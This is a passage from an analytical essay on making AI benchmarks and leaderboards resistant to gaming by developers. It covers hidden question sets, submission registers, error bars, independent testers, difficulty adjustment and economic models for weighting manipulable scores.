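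One solution is to publish some of the questions and hide the rest. A model that had memorised the published questions would score noticeably higher on them than on the hidden ones. Artificial Analysis uses this design, and in October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was only 0.2 points, so developers had probably gained little by training on the published questions. But the comparison wouldn't detect practice on similar questions, which would raise both scores.

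Fresh questions give stronger protection but cost more. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, limits the cost by collecting new problems that other people write for contests. In most fields, somebody has to pay experts to write them. Jackson and colleagues had an AI system write questions from authoritative sources and had people review them. This is cheaper but may let more mistakes through.

New questions also make it harder to follow progress. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. The operator can rerun older models on the new questions, but that costs money and becomes impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model.

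### Registers, error bars and outside testers

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena. A public register of every submission would address this problem, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can discount it for luck. Since 2005, medical journals have similarly required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

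The operator of a register could list the number of versions and their scores at once but name the versions only after release, in case developers object that a register would reveal their plans. A more serious limitation is that a register covers only tests the operator controls. Developers can get Arena's votes only through Arena, but they can run a published set of questions a thousand times on their own computers without telling anyone.

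The register is of little use if developers can later delete bad results, so scores should stay up, with a label for models that are no longer on sale. A permanent record may deter small companies that fear their early models will score poorly. Giving every company, whatever its size, the same fixed number of unpublished trials, and disclosing that number, would soften the rule.

Error bars cost almost nothing. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, the margin of error is roughly

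2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a rival with 82% may be no better. A score of 39% on 6,000 questions has a margin of about 1.3 points, so the three-point gap in accuracy between GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus was probably not due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If leaderboards showed close scores as ties, developers would have less reason to compete for half a point. But the margin only accounts for chance in which questions were picked, not for broken questions or for a developer that published the best of many versions.

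With outside testers, developers can't choose the tests, the settings or which results to publish. The four-model experiment in the *Nature* paper cost $2,778.56, which a university can afford, but tests that keep an AI agent working for hours cost far more. If the developer pays, it can choose a more lenient tester next time. Funding from a group of buyers, or from a levy on all developers, would be safer. The public would still have to trust the tester's competence, and the tester would need access to the same product that customers use.

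### Adjusting for difficulty

Developers that take the same test don't need risk adjustment, since they all face the same questions. It becomes necessary when the scores come from real use. Suppose that AI systems across the industry fail on 5% of medical questions and 1% of homework questions, and on 3% of all questions. One developer gets 90% medical questions and fails on 4% of its total. Another gets 10% medical questions and fails on 1.8%. New York's formula for surgeons compares them like this:

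| Developer | Observed failures | Expected failures | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly medical | 4.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Mostly homework | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

Without the adjustment, the first developer could improve its record by leaving medicine.

The developer shouldn't decide which questions count as medical, because it may overcount them, as New York's hospitals seem to have done with cases of lung disease. An outsider could classify a random sample of conversations instead, though this costs money and requires strong protection for users' privacy. The formula should also ignore anything the developer can influence. For example, chatbots may fail more often in very long conversations, but adjusting for length would excuse a company that designed its product to keep teenagers talking.

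Separate scores for each subject are simpler and often more useful. Jackson and colleagues tested models in six fields and found that the top models came from three companies, so a lawyer and a programmer might reasonably choose different models. But each score rests on fewer questions, so it has a wider margin of error.

### Leaving out the riskiest cases

Some cases may be too difficult to score fairly. The clinicians in OpenAI's study of mental-health conversations often disagreed about an answer, so a developer could lose points for answers many experts would approve of. If such cases dominate a score, the developer has a reason to stop serving people in distress. New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its public scores because of the same concern, and the evidence that this helped them is mixed.

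Leaving a type of case out of a public score removes developers' reason to avoid it, but also some of their reason to handle it well. It also leaves the people with the most at stake with the least public information, and gives developers an incentive to classify ordinary failures as excluded cases. An outside body should define the excluded group in advance by what the user asked, not by how the conversation ended, and publish how many cases it leaves out.

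AI testers rarely need to drop the cases they would rather not score altogether. They can leave these cases out of the headline score, have several experts review them separately, and report how often the experts disagree. Expert review is expensive, so the excluded group should be small.

### Giving a gameable score less weight

Even a well-designed score will reflect some gaming, so its users have to decide how much to rely on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that users should rely on it less than past data would suggest.

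Some developers are better at gaming a score, or more willing to do it, than others, so buyers can't tell whether a high score comes from a good product or from gaming. If every developer inflated its score by 10 points, buyers could just subtract 10. The more weight buyers put on the score, the more developers gain by gaming it, and the less buyers can learn from it.

In a simple version of the model, a buyer wants to estimate each product's quality and puts a weight w on its score. The score is true quality plus w times the developer's gaming ability. Quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally between developers, with a variance of 1. After a correction for average gaming, the buyer's average squared error is

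(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part is the error from paying too little attention to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming:

| Weight on the score | Error from neglecting real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A naive buyer would choose a weight of 1, because that was right before anybody gamed the score. Once developers respond, it is no better than ignoring the score. A buyer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data will settle at 0.68, the weight that fits the data developers produce in response to it. A weight of 0.59 is better still, because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the buyer uses the data but reduces gaming by every developer.

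A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. When buyers use it, developers game less, so the scores become more informative and buyers would then do better with a weight of 0.74. If they switch to 0.74, the gaming returns. Competing companies are unlikely to keep to the lower weight, because each gains by weighting the score more heavily while the others don't. A government that buys AI services on a large scale could commit to a rule more easily.

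The publisher of a score can also do some of this for buyers. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary that combines several measures into one score. The best score underweights some measures to discourage gaming and overweights others so that it is right on average. For instance, law schools have hired their own graduates to improve their places in the *US News* rankings. A ranking could give less weight to employment and more to bar exam results.

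A measure should get less weight the more schools or developers differ in their ability to game it. AI benchmarks vary a lot in this respect. Disguising the problems in SWE-bench Verified hardly changed the gap between two models, so a buyer comparing those two could mostly ignore the inflation in their scores. But Baidu's ERNIE fell from first place to last when researchers discounted the questions it had recited, so a buyer should trust scores like those much less.

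Ball's method works only if buyers can't see the separate measures, since they could otherwise undo the weighting. This conflicts with publishing figures for harmful answers and over-refusals side by side. For AI, publishing the separate figures seems more valuable, because buyers use the same model for different purposes and a secret formula would be hard to trust. The theory is more useful for choosing the weights in a headline ranking, since many readers will never check the figures behind it.

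### If every score will be gamed

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a buyer who adjusts to gaming always does better than one who ignores the score, although a naive buyer may do worse. With a weight of 0.68, a gamed score still removes about two thirds of the buyer's error. The model supports a weaker conclusion than a common version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which taken literally would be a reason to publish no scores at all.

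That model also treats everything developers do to raise the score as waste, though in practice some of it improves the product. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can game a test, improve or do nothing, and who weigh each option's cost against its effectiveness. The designer of a score can therefore discourage gaming by making it less cost-effective than improvement, without having to make it impossible. If a developer can gain 10 points by spending $1 million on a better product or $400,000 on gaming, it will choose gaming. If hidden questions reduce the gain from gaming to 3 points, each point costs about $133,000 through gaming and $100,000 through improvement.

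A score can also improve quality a lot without measuring it directly. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) describes a case in which scoring a proxy is close to the best way to raise quality.

Some gaming is therefore tolerable. If a leaderboard score rises by 10 points and a fresh test confirms 7 of them, users are better off, provided the developer didn't neglect something more important to raise the score. For coding models that kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their scores on disguised problems, most of the improvement was probably real. New York's early report cards may have led surgeons to neglect something more important, since sicker heart patients returned to hospital more often while surgeons' published results improved.

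Telling real improvement from gaming takes a second measure that developers can't easily influence, such as a new set of questions each year or failure rates in customers' own records. A benchmark's operator could announce in advance that it will retire the benchmark if scores keep rising while the second measure stays flat.
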